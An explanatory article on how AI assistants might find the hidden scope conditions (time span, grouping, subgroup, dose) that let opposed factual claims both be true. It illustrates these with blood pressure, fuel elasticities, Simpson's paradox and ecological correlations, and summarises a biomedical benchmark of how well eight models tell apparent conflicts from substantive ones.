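# Training AI assistants to find the hidden conditions behind factual disagreements

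## When two opposed factual claims can both be true

People often ask AI assistants to settle factual disputes on which published sources conflict, such as whether a diet works or whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Some of these disputes last because one side is wrong and won't admit it, but others last because each side is right about a different case and neither has said which. If an assistant picks one side in a dispute of the second kind, it rejects a true claim. If it lists both views without saying when each holds or which has better support, it doesn't help the person who asked. A better answer states the conditions under which each claim is true, and developers can try to train assistants to look for them. But it is nearly always possible to think of some condition, so an assistant trained this way can also explain away a real disagreement.

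"Exercise raises blood pressure" and "exercise lowers blood pressure" can both be true of the same woman, the first while she is running and the second while she is sitting in a chair after some months of regular running. The 2025 review *The structural and functional aspects of exercise-induced cardiac remodeling* explains the rise by stating that mean arterial pressure equals cardiac output (the blood the heart pumps per minute) multiplied by total peripheral resistance (how strongly the vessels oppose the flow). During running or cycling, the vessels in the working muscles widen and resistance falls, but output increases three- to five-fold, which more than offsets the fall. During heavy lifting, output changes little but resistance rises, and pressure can pass 300 millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

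In the training studies pooled by the meta-analysis *Effect of exercise training on the renin–angiotensin–aldosterone system*, resting systolic pressure, the peak with each heartbeat, fell by 6.2 mmHg on average, and resting diastolic pressure, the low between beats, fell by 4.5. The same person can have higher pressure during exercise and lower resting pressure after weeks of training. In a 2026 study of distance runners, *Applying ischemic preconditioning prior to endurance training improves hematological profile and performance*, the control group's resting systolic pressure fell from 121 mmHg to 117 with training. During exercise, their pressure peaked at 235 mmHg before the training period and 225 after it.

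"During a session" and "at rest, after months of training" are scope conditions. A scope condition states the circumstances in which a claim holds, such as the time span, population, place, dose or level of grouping. Two claims are in apparent conflict when they seem opposed but are both true once each has its scope condition. They are in substantive conflict when they concern the same circumstances and cannot both be true. A reconciliation explains how two seemingly opposed claims can both be true.

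Whether exercise raises or lowers blood pressure depends on whether the person is still exercising when the reading is taken. Pressure rises during exercise, then dips for a few hours after a single session, by 4.8 mmHg systolic and 3.2 diastolic in a meta-analysis that *Exercise for Prevention and Relief of Cardiovascular Disease* cites. It is therefore slightly wrong to say that exercise raises blood pressure in the short term and lowers it in the long term, because someone who takes a reading an hour after one run can correctly report a drop.

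### The missing variable

In logical terms, the bare claims leave out a variable. Write Δ(s) for the change in blood pressure that exercise brings about in circumstances s, where s records when someone takes the reading and what they compare it with. Side A says that exercise raises blood pressure and has s = a in mind, a reading in mid-session. Side B denies it and has s = b in mind, a resting reading after months of training. Without s, the claims are

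Δ > 0 and Δ < 0,

and no number is both. With s written in, they are

Δ(a) > 0 and Δ(b) < 0,

which are compatible for the dull reason that a function can be positive at one point and negative at another. The contradiction returns only where both sides make a claim about the same s. If A's condition is wide enough to take in b as well, they still disagree about b. (The variable need not be time. It can be the level at which someone groups the data, as when a trend inside every group reverses in the pooled figures.)

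Without stated conditions, "exercise raises blood pressure" has other readings, which cause problems later. If it means that Δ(s) > 0 for every s, then A is wrong, and so is B if B's claim is equally sweeping. If it means only that Δ(s) > 0 for some s, then both sides are right but neither has said much. Most people who say such a sentence plausibly mean something in between, that it holds in the cases they are thinking of.

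Adding a condition to each of two opposed claims resolves the dispute only if three requirements are met. Each claim must be true under its condition, which takes evidence to establish. Each side must have meant its condition, or be willing to accept it on hearing it. And the two sides must not still disagree once either condition is specified. Suppose one physician warns a patient that blood pressure rises during heavy lifts, and a colleague prescribes brisk walking to lower resting blood pressure. Any dispute between them would meet all three requirements. Measurements support both claims, each physician would readily accept the other's condition, and they would predict much the same readings from the same patient.

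### Disputes that need a different answer

A man might believe that years of running raise resting blood pressure because the temporary rises during each run accumulate, while his doctor disagrees. An assistant could tell them that they are both right, since blood pressure does rise during a run. This would be a false reconciliation, which treats a substantive conflict as only apparent by naming a condition that does not explain it. The man's claim is about resting pressure, and on average it is wrong, so the useful reply is to tell him that.

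Other disputes are about what a word means. David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), starts with William James's story of a man who circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. James's companions agree about where the man and the squirrel went, but disagree about whether the man went round the squirrel. "Going round" could mean passing to the north, east, south and west of the animal, or being in front of it, then to its right, then behind it, then to its left. Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression in the sentence means. His test is to ban the expression and see whether the parties can find anything left to disagree about. It is hard to find anything in the argument over Pluto once "planet" is banned. But if people arguing about determinism ban "free will", some of them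 will still disagree about whether determinism rules out moral responsibility, so their dispute wasn't only about the term.

The line between disagreements over a word's meaning and disagreements caused by hidden conditions is blurry. If one speaker calls Michael Jordan tall, meaning tall for an academic, and another denies it, meaning tall for a basketball player, Chalmers counts the dispute as verbal, although "for an academic" looks much like a scope condition. One could similarly say that A uses "exercise" to mean a session and B uses it to mean a training programme. A workable way to separate the cases is to ask what the parties still had to learn. James's companions had nothing to learn about the squirrel. Someone who has seen only treadmill readings may not know how three months of training affect resting blood pressure, and needs data rather than a definition to accept B's claim.

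Chalmers also points out that whether a dispute is verbal depends on the parties and what they already agree about, not on the sentence alone. Likewise, the two sentences about exercise don't conflict between the two physicians, but they do between the runner and his doctor. An assistant that sees only the sentences cannot always tell whether they conflict. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right thing is to declare it over. The same goes for a merely apparent conflict, so a mistaken diagnosis can end an inquiry that should have continued.

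Stating the conditions under which a claim holds does not resolve disputes about values. Two people can accept that exercise training lowers resting systolic blood pressure by about 6 mmHg and still disagree about whether a health service should pay for gym memberships. An assistant can help them agree on the size of the reduction, but it cannot find a condition that settles how much the reduction is worth.

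Some disputes can be only partly resolved this way. Even after everyone distinguishes blood pressure during exercise from blood pressure at rest, they can still disagree about whose resting pressure training lowers. The physiologist Charles Tipton, in *Career perspective*, reports that training clearly lowers resting pressure in animals whose pressure was normal beforehand. The results were much less consistent in animals with high blood pressure: five of the ten groups that Tipton's laboratory trained showed no drop, and Tipton writes that the team had no meaningful explanation. The human data also leave room for disagreement. In the meta-analysis of training studies, about 85 per cent of the variation in the systolic results was beyond what chance would produce, which suggests that further conditions affect the outcome.

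It is also unclear whether training changes the peak blood pressure that people reach during exercise. The peak fell from 235 to 225 mmHg in a control group of runners who only trained, but rose from 227 to 238 in runners who combined the same training with ischemic preconditioning, a procedure that briefly restricts blood flow beforehand. *Effect of Exercise Training on Exercise Tolerance and Level of Oxidative Stress* reports that it stayed near 157 in 30 cancer patients. An assistant that only said "you are both right" would hide these differences.

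### Why authors leave the condition out

People leave out the short phrase that could end a quarrel partly because researchers want laws that hold everywhere. They strip out time and place, and the conditions tend to go too. In sociology, Bernard Cohen of Stanford began to press for explicit scope conditions in the 1970s, and he and Henry Walker made the case in a 1985 article on scope statements. A Boston College sociologist who worked with both, 哈威廉 (1997), illustrates their argument in *关于社会学定律的“限界条件”* ("On the 'scope conditions' of sociological laws") with two opposed laws. Under one, people of higher rank in a group depart more freely from its norms, while under the other, they embody those norms more fully. Evidence supported both. Cohen proposed that the first law holds in established groups and the second in newly formed ones.

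Cohen's condition is abstract, since a newly formed group can turn up in any country or century, so the law stays general. The law of falling bodies is general in the same way, although a chair and a feather land together only in a vacuum. The condition repairs the law neatly, but 哈威廉 reports no study that tested it by sorting groups by age. 哈威廉 also points out that the narrower a law's scope, the harder it is to falsify, so researchers should widen the scope step by step as the law's predictions succeed. An assistant that adds conditions to rescue a claim narrows its scope instead, and each added condition excludes some possible counterevidence.

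Researchers can state in advance the conditions under which a claim should hold. Expectation states theory, a research programme on status in small groups, predicts that higher-status members get more chances to speak and have more influence. The prediction applies only to groups whose members believe that the task has a correct answer and that they ought to take one another's views into account. Friends choosing a restaurant would not be a counterexample, because they don't think there is a correct choice. *On Scope Conditions* (Foschi, 1997) uses this programme to discuss how experimenters can build such conditions into a design and then check that the design met them.

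Most authors have more incentive to make broad claims than to spell out the conditions under which those claims hold. *Splitting versus lumping* (Siponen, Klaavuniemi and Xiao, 2023) describes this incentive in information systems, the academic field that studies how organisations use computing. Influential writers there treat broad theories as strong and warn that readers may find narrow ones unimportant. When a finding holds only for one country or one type of worker, authors tend to mention this under "limitations". The article is a commentary on one field and draws on what methodologists have written rather than a count of papers, but the incentive is hardly unique to that field.

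Famous work can also be vague about scope. Tversky and Kahneman motivated cumulative prospect theory, their account of choice under risk, with two studies. In each, about half of the participants broke a rule called independence, which leaves open whether the theory also applies to the other half. *Four Internal Inconsistencies in Tversky and Kahneman's (1992) Cumulative Prospect Theory Article* uses this as a case study in ambiguous scope and urges theorists to state a theory's intended scope when they first propose it.

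Some conditions are hard to state in full, even for a careful author. Philosophers discuss them in work on *ceteris paribus* laws, which hold "other things being equal". Birds can fly, other things being equal, but any finite list of exceptions (penguins, broken wings, oil spills) will miss some. Earman and Roberts (1999) see little hope of a finite description of everything that could interfere with such a law. Strevens (2012), in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, says that specifying the conditions in full would be daunting, with many sub-clauses and footnotes, and notes that some writers think the specification would be infinitely long.

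The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) presents the result as a dilemma. A law that has exceptions is false if stated without a clause, but adding an open-ended clause ("unless something interferes") risks making it trivial, because it then amounts to saying that birds fly except when they don't. These two versions of the law closely resemble the two unhelpful readings of the exercise claim, "for every s" and "for some s".

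Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a test that is relevant to an assistant looking for hidden conditions: anyone who blames an exception on an interfering factor must have evidence for that factor apart from the exception itself. This rules out the crudest excuses, but it is too weak. Earman and Roberts replied with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, the supposed law that all spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal. Whenever a sphere fails to conduct, its molecular structure explains the failure, and anyone can verify that structure independently. Yet being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity, so a real and verifiable condition can still be used to defend a claim that should be rejected.

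Marc Lange's account, also in the encyclopedia, explains that scientists can leave conditions unstated because they learn in training which interferences count. An economist who says that a larger supply lowers the price need not add "unless a comet destroys all life on Earth", and colleagues know roughly which exceptions the economist would add. Lange contrasts this with a runner who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile but adds a new proviso after each failure, such as "except on this track" or "except on sunny Tuesdays in March", and so has committed to nothing. Outsiders have trouble telling the economist from the runner because both leave the condition unstated.

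When two factual claims seem to conflict, an assistant has to notice that they may concern different circumstances, work out what each side assumed, and propose a condition under which both would be true. It then has to check that condition against the evidence and with the people who disagree. This may require looking for their crux, a question whose answer would change someone's conclusion. If the condition fails, the assistant has to say that the conflict is real and which side the evidence favours.

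## How time span, grouping and population reverse a finding

The dispute over exercise and blood pressure depended on when someone took the reading. Authors commonly leave out the time span, how they grouped their data, whether they mean a person or a population, and which subgroup, dose or outcome they studied (one list of such conditions for biomedical claims has 13 entries). Each kind of condition affects results through different arithmetic, and a reader who knows that arithmetic can often tell which kind to look for and sometimes rule one out.

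### Short run and long run

A price elasticity is the percentage by which purchases change when the price rises by 1 per cent. *The Pricing of Gasoline Grades* (2016) cites estimates for petrol of about −0.26 in the short run and −0.86 in the long run. One politician could say that a fuel tax barely reduces petrol use and another that it reduces use a good deal, and both could cite a respectable figure. The estimates differ because, just after a price rise, people still live the same distance from work and own the same car. Over several years they can move house or buy a car that uses less fuel.

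Scott (2011), in *Demand and Price Volatility*, counts the partial-adjustment model among the traditional models of demand. Let p be the logarithm of the price, and q* the logarithm of the amount people would buy once they had fully adjusted to it:

q* = a + εp,

where ε is the long-run elasticity. Each year people close only a fraction λ of the gap between last year's consumption and q*:

q(t) − q(t−1) = λ[q* − q(t−1)].

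The first-year elasticity is therefore λε. If λ is 0.2 and ε is −0.8, the first-year elasticity is −0.16, so a 10 per cent price rise cuts consumption by about 1.6 per cent in the first year and eventually by about 8 per cent. After n years the elasticity is ε[1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ], which gives −0.54 after five years and −0.71 after ten. "Short run" and "long run" refer only loosely to points on this curve, and a proper scope condition would give the number of years.

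With λ between 0 and 1, the elasticity has the same sign at every date. In this model, the time span can explain why people disagree about whether the effect is small or large, but it can't make it true that higher petrol prices lead people to buy more.

Two short-run estimates can also differ. Scott argues that if drivers form habits and look ahead, volatile prices make them respond less to any given price change. *Evidence of a Shift in the Short-Run Price Elasticity of Gasoline Demand* points out that most American studies used data from the 1970s and 1980s, and that drivers' behaviour may have changed since. An assistant that attributed every gap between estimates to time span would miss both explanations.

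When a country's currency loses value, the effect on its trade balance (exports minus imports) can change sign over time. In the first weeks, as the textbook chapter *The J-Curve Effect* explains, existing contracts fix prices and quantities. Importers who have not hedged against currency changes pay more domestic money for the same goods, and the balance falls. As traders renegotiate, the weaker currency makes exports cheaper abroad and imports more expensive at home, and the balance recovers, so its path over time looks like a letter J.

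Suppose a country exports and imports 100 billion dollars' worth of goods each, and foreign currency becomes 10 per cent more expensive. The import bill rises to 110 billion, leaving a trade deficit of 10 billion. If foreigners later buy 8 per cent more of the country's exports and residents buy 6 per cent fewer imports, exports rise to 108 billion and imports fall to 103.4 billion, giving a surplus of 4.6 billion. Under the Marshall–Lerner condition, a small depreciation starting from balanced trade improves the balance if the export and import elasticities, ignoring their signs, add up to more than 1. Here they add up to 1.4 in the long run. If traders close a fifth of the remaining gap between current and long-run trade volumes each quarter, as in the petrol model, the sum is only 0.28 in the first quarter and passes 1 in the sixth.

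The evidence for the later rise is better than the evidence for the initial fall. Bleaney and Tian, in *Exchange Rates and Trade Balance Adjustment*, studied 87 countries from 1994 to 2010 and found that the trade balance improves in the long run after a depreciation, though more slowly in industrial countries. Yazgan and Ozturk looked for a J-curve in 33 countries and found no evidence of one. Some countries may still have an initial dip that doesn't show up in a panel of many countries. But an assistant that told two disputants that one was right about this year and the other about later years would be relying on a textbook mechanism that the data don't reliably support.

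### Simpson's paradox

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared ways of removing kidney stones. They counted a treatment as successful if, after three months, the stones were gone or smaller than 2 millimetres. Open surgery succeeded in 78 per cent of patients, and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, which removes stones through a small puncture, in 83 per cent. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) splits the same patients by the size of their stones:

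| | Open surgery | Small puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better with small stones and better with large ones, yet worse overall. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Each overall rate is a weighted average of the two rates above it, and the weights differ. About three-quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, which are harder to treat, against less than a quarter of the puncture patients:

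open surgery: 0.25 × 93% + 0.75 × 73% ≈ 78%

small puncture: 0.77 × 87% + 0.23 × 69% ≈ 83%.

To compare the operations fairly, one can ask what would happen if every patient had the same one. *A First Course in Causal Inference* treats stone size as a confounder, a variable that affects both which treatment people get and how they fare. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) sets up the calculation, which weights both treatments by the mix of stones among all 700 patients, 51 per cent small and 49 per cent large. Open surgery then comes out at about 83 per cent and the puncture at about 78, almost exactly the original figures with the labels swapped. (This assumes that the two sets of patients didn't differ in other ways that matter, such as general health.)

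The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) describes two conditions that each rule out a reversal. The first is that both treatments have the same mix of patients, as they roughly will in a large randomised trial, so the weights are equal. The second is that one treatment's worst subgroup does better than the other's best. The kidney figures don't meet the second condition, because open surgery's 73 per cent success rate for large stones is below the puncture's 87 per cent for small ones. The encyclopedia also cites simulations in which reversals occurred in under 3 per cent of cases, though researchers who can split real data in dozens of ways may find them more often.

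### Which figure answers the question

Someone who favours the puncture and someone who favours open surgery can both describe the hospital records correctly, the first for patients overall and the second for patients with stones of a given size. But they are probably arguing about which operation works better, and they can't both be right about that. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, states a theorem that an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely in the whole population, provided the action does not change the sizes of the subgroups. Choosing an operation doesn't change the size of the stone that a patient arrives with. So if the split figures measure the effect of the operation, the pooled figures are misleading, and it is wrong to tell the two people that they are both right.

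The numbers alone don't show that the split figures are the right ones. The same table could describe two drugs, with rows for patients who had low and high blood pressure after treatment. The second drug would then have brought 270 of its 350 patients to low blood pressure, and the first only 87. If the drugs help by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients who ended up with the same blood pressure leaves out the second drug's main benefit. The pooled success rates, 83 per cent for the second drug and 78 per cent for the first, are then the right comparison, provided the two drugs were given to otherwise similar patients. Blood pressure here is a mediator, a variable through which a treatment produces its effect. *Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023) draws the same contrast, accepting the split figures for kidney stones and the pooled figures for blood pressure.

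Pearl turns this into a rule, the back-door criterion, which uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. With a single third variable, the criterion supports using the split figures if the treatment does not affect that variable and the variable blocks every path from the treatment to the outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. Stone size meets both conditions because it influences the surgeon's choice and the result, and the choice does not influence stone size. Blood pressure after treatment fails the first condition because the treatment affects it.

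Timing is only a rough guide to which variables to split by. A variable that precedes the treatment can still be the wrong one if it has two hidden causes, one that also affects the treatment and another that also affects the outcome. Splitting by it creates an association between the two causes, even if they were unrelated before. Pearl illustrates this with two coin tosses, which are independent until you learn that at least one came up tails. If you then learn that the first was heads, you know the second was tails.

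Splitting the data further can reverse the answer again. In another of Pearl's examples, students who smoke get higher grades than those who don't, but lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again within every combination of age and parental income. An assistant that looks for variables that flip a result will sometimes find one that doesn't matter. It needs a causal reason for the split, based on knowledge of how the treatment, the outcome and the third variable came about.

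In some cases both figures answer a sensible question. *A First Course in Causal Inference* reprints the admissions data for the six largest graduate departments at Berkeley, which admitted 45 per cent of male applicants and 30 per cent of female ones. Within departments the gap mostly shrank to little or nothing, and department A admitted 82 per cent of women but only 62 per cent of men. Department A was easy to get into, and 31 per cent of the men applied there but only 6 per cent of the women. It is therefore true that women applying to Berkeley were less likely to get in, but the figures also support the claim that the departments did not generally favour men, as long as male and female applicants to a department were similarly qualified.

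The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general point with birth control pills. In its example, the pills promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes clots. A researcher has to hold pregnancy fixed to isolate the chemical's effect, but should not do so when measuring the pill's net effect. Two doctors who disagreed about whether the pill causes clots might each have a different one of these effects in mind.

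### Groups and the people in them

The kidney figures count individual patients, but other data describe only groups, and the pattern across groups can be the opposite of the pattern across people. The sociologist Robinson used the 1930 United States census to compare foreign birth with illiteracy in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). About 9.9 per cent of foreign-born people were illiterate, against 3.1 per cent of native-born people, a correlation of +0.118 (on a scale from −1 to +1). But states with a larger share of immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, and the correlation across states was −0.526.

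The usual explanation is that immigrants settled where the native-born population was more literate. In each of two hypothetical states, 10 per cent of immigrants are illiterate. In the first, immigrants make up 20 per cent of the population and 1 per cent of natives are illiterate, so the overall rate is 2.8 per cent. In the second, immigrants make up 2 per cent of the population and 6 per cent of natives are illiterate, so the overall rate is about 6.1 per cent. The state with more immigrants has less illiteracy, even though immigrants are less literate than natives in both states.

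Robinson derived an equation that links the two levels. Rearranged, it is

r = η₁η₂rₑ + √(1 − η₁²) √(1 − η₂²) r_w,

where r is the correlation across all individuals, rₑ the ecological correlation (the one across groups) and r_w the average correlation among individuals within a group. η₁ and η₂ measure how strongly each variable clusters by group. If both are 0.2, rₑ gets a weight of 0.04 and r_w a weight of 0.96, so even a strong pattern across states says almost nothing about people. The choice of groups matters too. When Robinson merged the states into nine large divisions, the correlation went from −0.526 to −0.619. "At the group level" is therefore an incomplete scope condition until someone names the groups.

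Such reversals are still easy to find. *Mind the level* criticises two psychology articles that used national data to draw conclusions about individuals. One of them reported a correlation of −0.50 between religiosity and life satisfaction across countries, while meta-analyses of individuals find that more religious people are more satisfied. Richer countries had somewhat higher suicide rates, but among individuals low socioeconomic status is a risk factor for suicide. Both findings in each pair can be true. But an assistant should point out the mistake if someone cites the correlation across countries to argue that becoming less religious would make a person happier.

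Robinson concluded that group figures can't substitute for individual ones. Some epidemiologists think readers drew too simple a lesson from this. In a reanalysis of Robinson's data described by Harvard Medical School, S. V. Subramanian, Nancy Krieger and co-authors argue that individual correlations can't fully explain individual outcomes either, because where people live also affects those outcomes. An assistant that treated the individual figure as the true one by default would make a similar mistake by overlooking the effects of place.

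### Most of the danger and most of the cases

Two claims about risk can differ in a similar way without any reversal in the data. In a group of 1,000 people, suppose 50 have a 10 per cent chance of developing a disease and 950 have a 2 per cent chance. The expected number of cases is 5 among the 50 and 19 among the 950. Each member of the small group is five times as likely to develop the disease, but nearly four-fifths of the expected cases are in the large group. A doctor who says "it's a disease of high-risk people" and an official who says "most patients weren't at high risk" are describing the same figures.

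The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose built an argument on this arithmetic in 1985. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* recounts how he separated the question of why a particular person falls ill from why one population has more illness than another. Doctors can look for the people at greatest risk and protect them, or health authorities can try to lower everyone's risk a little. In the example, halving the risk of the 50 high-risk people prevents 2.5 cases, while cutting everyone's risk by a fifth prevents 4.8.

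The second policy does little for any one person. It lowers the risk for someone in the large group from 2 per cent to 1.6 per cent, so 250 people must take part to prevent one case. Among the 50, treating 20 people prevents one case. Rose called this the prevention paradox, and *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* connects it to the number of people doctors must treat for one to benefit. *Combating Disease Mongering* criticizes later writers for accepting Rose's argument but forgetting the warnings that came with it, above all that everyone bears the side effects of a measure that helps few.

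Rose's conclusion also depends on the numbers. If the 950 had a risk of 0.2 per cent, they would produce about 2 cases while the 50 would still produce 5, and the official would be wrong. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* says that targeting a high-risk group can be more efficient for diseases whose cases arise mainly in that group. An assistant has to multiply each group's size by its risk before it tells the doctor and the official that they are both right.

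### When the effect depends on the subgroup

A treatment can help some people and harm others. The simplest model of this is

y = b₁x + b₂s + b₃xs,

where y is the outcome, x the treatment and s a moderator, a variable on which the size or direction of the treatment's effect depends. Raising x by one unit changes y by b₁ + b₃s. The effect is zero at s = −b₁/b₃ and has opposite signs on either side. The coefficient b₂ drops out: it describes how s affects the outcome when x is zero, and it can be large without making any difference to what the treatment does.

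Suppose x is irrigation, s is weekly rainfall in millimetres and y is crop yield, with b₁ = 3 and b₃ = −0.1. An extra unit of irrigation adds 2 to the yield where 10 millimetres fall and subtracts 2 where 50 fall. The effect changes sign at 30 millimetres. Agronomists working in a dry valley and a wet one could publish opposite findings, and a study with equal numbers of fields in each could report no effect. But if rainfall in the region never exceeds 20 millimetres, irrigation always helps, and rainfall explains only why it helps some fields more. A hidden condition can resolve a dispute about direction only if the effect changes sign within the range of cases that the two sides are talking about.

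People easily confuse this kind of interaction with Simpson's paradox, a mistake the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against. In Simpson's paradox, splitting the data changes the result in the same way in every subgroup. In the kidney data, open surgery leads by about 6 percentage points for small stones and 4 for large ones, so there is little sign of an interaction. A patient would get the same advice about success rates whatever the size of the stone, whereas a farmer asking about irrigation needs to say which valley the farm is in.

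A treatment's effect can also change sign with its dose. If a dose of x gives an outcome of y = 4x − x², doses of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give outcomes of 0, 3, 4 and 3. A trial that raises the dose from 0 to 1 finds a benefit, and one that raises it from 2 to 3 finds harm. The comparison group matters too, because a dose of 3 works when compared with no treatment but makes things worse when compared with a dose of 2.

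The choice of outcome can matter as much. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Percutaneous nephrolithotomy versus open surgery*, pooled studies comparing puncture and open operations for staghorn stones, which are large, branching stones that fill much of the kidney. The odds of being stone-free immediately after the puncture operation were about 0.29 times those after open surgery. In the final count, the difference was not statistically significant, and the puncture operation caused fewer complications. A surgeon who calls open surgery more effective and a colleague who sees no advantage in it may be counting stones at different times. However, the final comparison is imprecise, with an odds ratio anywhere from 0.64 to 2.15, so it doesn't establish that the operations end up equally good.

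### What a text reveals and what needs data

An assistant can often find the time span, dose, outcome and comparison group in a study's abstract or methods section. The level of grouping is usually there too, and sometimes the wording shows it. For example, the phrase "states with more immigrants" shows that a finding is about states. To do Rose's arithmetic, an assistant needs only each group's size and risk, which a text may report or the assistant may be able to look up.

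Reading alone is seldom enough to confirm Simpson's paradox. The abstract by Charig and colleagues gives overall success rates without a breakdown by stone size, so nobody could work out the reversal from it. Someone who knew that surgeons choose an operation partly by stone size could suspect a reversal, but would need the success rates for each stone size to confirm it. Confirming an interaction likewise requires estimating the effect at different values of the moderator, which usually takes a much larger sample than estimating the average effect. Opposite results from a dry valley and a wet one make rainfall worth checking, but the two valleys also differ in soil, crops and farmers.

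## Can models tell an apparent conflict from a real one?

Before an assistant looks for a hidden condition, it has to judge whether one is likely to exist. Researchers can test this judgement by asking a model to classify a set of findings and checking its label against the one experts approved. Nearly all the tests so far use biomedical abstracts. In the most carefully checked test, models on average recognised only about half of the apparent conflicts and half of the substantive ones.

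### Four labels for a set of abstracts

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, tested eight models on 3,602 questions about how one thing, such as a drug or a gene, affects or relates to another. Each question comes with two to four abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The models may use nothing else, so their scores don't depend on how well they search. They choose one of four labels:

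| Label | Meaning | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible | The findings agree or complement one another | 1,440 |
| Apparent conflict | The findings seem opposed, but the conditions that the studies report explain why | 901 |
| Substantive conflict | The findings are opposed, and nothing in the abstracts reconciles them | 780 |
| Insufficient evidence | The abstracts don't establish the relationship in the question | 481 |

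The last label covers cases where the abstracts are closely related to the question but don't answer it. For example, one question is how sodium affects the hormone prolactin, but the abstracts are all about how prolactin affects sodium.

One of the apparent conflicts is about how oxidised LDL (oxLDL), a damaged form of the particle that carries cholesterol in the blood, affects cytochrome c, a protein that cells release when they begin to self-destruct. One study found that oxLDL increased the release of cytochrome c in muscle cells from the human aorta, while another reported reduced movement of the protein in monocytic cells, which resemble a type of white blood cell. The scope condition is the type of cell. Two separate studies can't show that the cell type, rather than the dose or the timing, produced the opposite results. The "apparent conflict" label means only that the reported conditions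 offer a reasonable explanation.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was also one of the eight models tested, proposed a label and a reference answer for each question. Two expert reviewers checked 5,000 of these proposals. Zhang and colleagues kept the 4,165 for which both reviewers accepted the label, the fit between question and answer, and the evidence for the answer. A language model then filtered out borderline cases.

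The reviewers gave the same verdict on 88 per cent of the labels, but much of that agreement could be chance, because they accepted most of what they saw. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Both reviewers accepted at least 83 per cent of the labels. Two people who accepted labels that often at random would agree about 80 per cent of the time, so kappa is roughly 0.4 at best. Dropping the disputed items makes the remaining labels more reliable, but experts evidently find some of these cases hard to judge.

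### How often models choose the right label

Recall is the share of items with a given label that a model identifies correctly. Averaged over the eight models, it was much lower for the two kinds of conflict than for the other labels:

| Correct label | Mean recall | Most common downgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 80.5% | |
| Apparent conflict | 47.8% | 29.7% called compatible |
| Substantive conflict | 50.6% | 34.9% called apparent |
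| Insufficient evidence | 76.7% | |

The best models did considerably better than these averages. GPT-6.1 Terra labelled 78.98 per cent of all questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 78.43 per cent, while the weakest model, Gemma-3-27B, scored 50.06 per cent. Always choosing "compatible" would score 40 per cent. Even if all of GPT-6.1 Terra's roughly 757 errors were on the 1,681 conflicts, it would have recognised 55 per cent of them, compared with an average of 49 per cent for all eight models. Medical training helped a little. MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma for medicine, scored 57.44 per cent, but Qwen3.5-9B, a general model a third of its size, scored 58.86 per cent.

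These scores may understate what the models can do, because GPT-6.1 Terra ran with its reasoning switched off and Gemini 3.6 Flash with only minimal reasoning. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score suggests how much the set-up matters. The model had proposed every label in the benchmark with reasoning switched on, so it would have scored 100 per cent by repeating its own judgements. It scored 61.74 in the test, where it had different instructions. Some of that gap may come from close calls that the model would decide differently on another attempt.

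Of the two common downgrades, calling a substantive conflict apparent is more serious than calling an apparent conflict compatible. All the findings can be true in both a compatible set and an apparent conflict, and the labels differ only in whether the findings look opposed. An assistant that overlooks the tension between the two oxLDL studies might still report each result with its cell type. Calling a substantive conflict apparent is a false reconciliation. The average model did this with more than a third of the substantive conflicts, although its instructions warned that a difference in methods alone doesn't resolve a disagreement. Calling an apparent conflict substantive was rarer. Since 47.8 per cent of apparent conflicts were labelled correctly and 29.7 per cent were labelled "compatible", at most 22.5 per cent can have been labelled "substantive".

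How far a user can trust the label "apparent conflict" also depends on how common each kind of conflict is. In this benchmark, the average model gave that label to about 431 of the 901 apparent conflicts and 272 of the 780 substantive ones, so 39 per cent of the conflicts it called apparent were substantive. But the benchmark deliberately includes many substantive conflicts. In the full collection of 88,617 questions it was drawn from, DeepSeek's unreviewed labels include five apparent conflicts for every substantive one. If the average model applied the label at the same rates there, it would be wrong about 13 per cent of the time when it called a conflict apparent. The error rate would presumably be higher for an assistant that mostly receives disputes from people who have already ruled out the easy explanations.

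### When the question supplies the condition

Zhang and colleagues also had the models answer the questions, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave each answer two scores. One measures behaviour, such as whether the answer commits to a position, cites abstracts that support it and stays consistent. The other measures agreement with the reference answer.

The models did well on apparent conflicts, and 72 to 93 per cent of their answers matched the reference. But the researchers had rewritten these questions to include the condition. For example, they asked how oxLDL affects cytochrome c release in human aortic vascular smooth muscle cells, rather than just how it affects cytochrome c. A model could answer by finding the one abstract about those cells. People who bring a dispute to an assistant usually haven't noticed the condition, so they can't put it in the question. The recall of 47.8 per cent is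 a better guide to how models would do on such questions, and even that overstates their ability, because a model can choose the label "apparent conflict" without naming the right condition.

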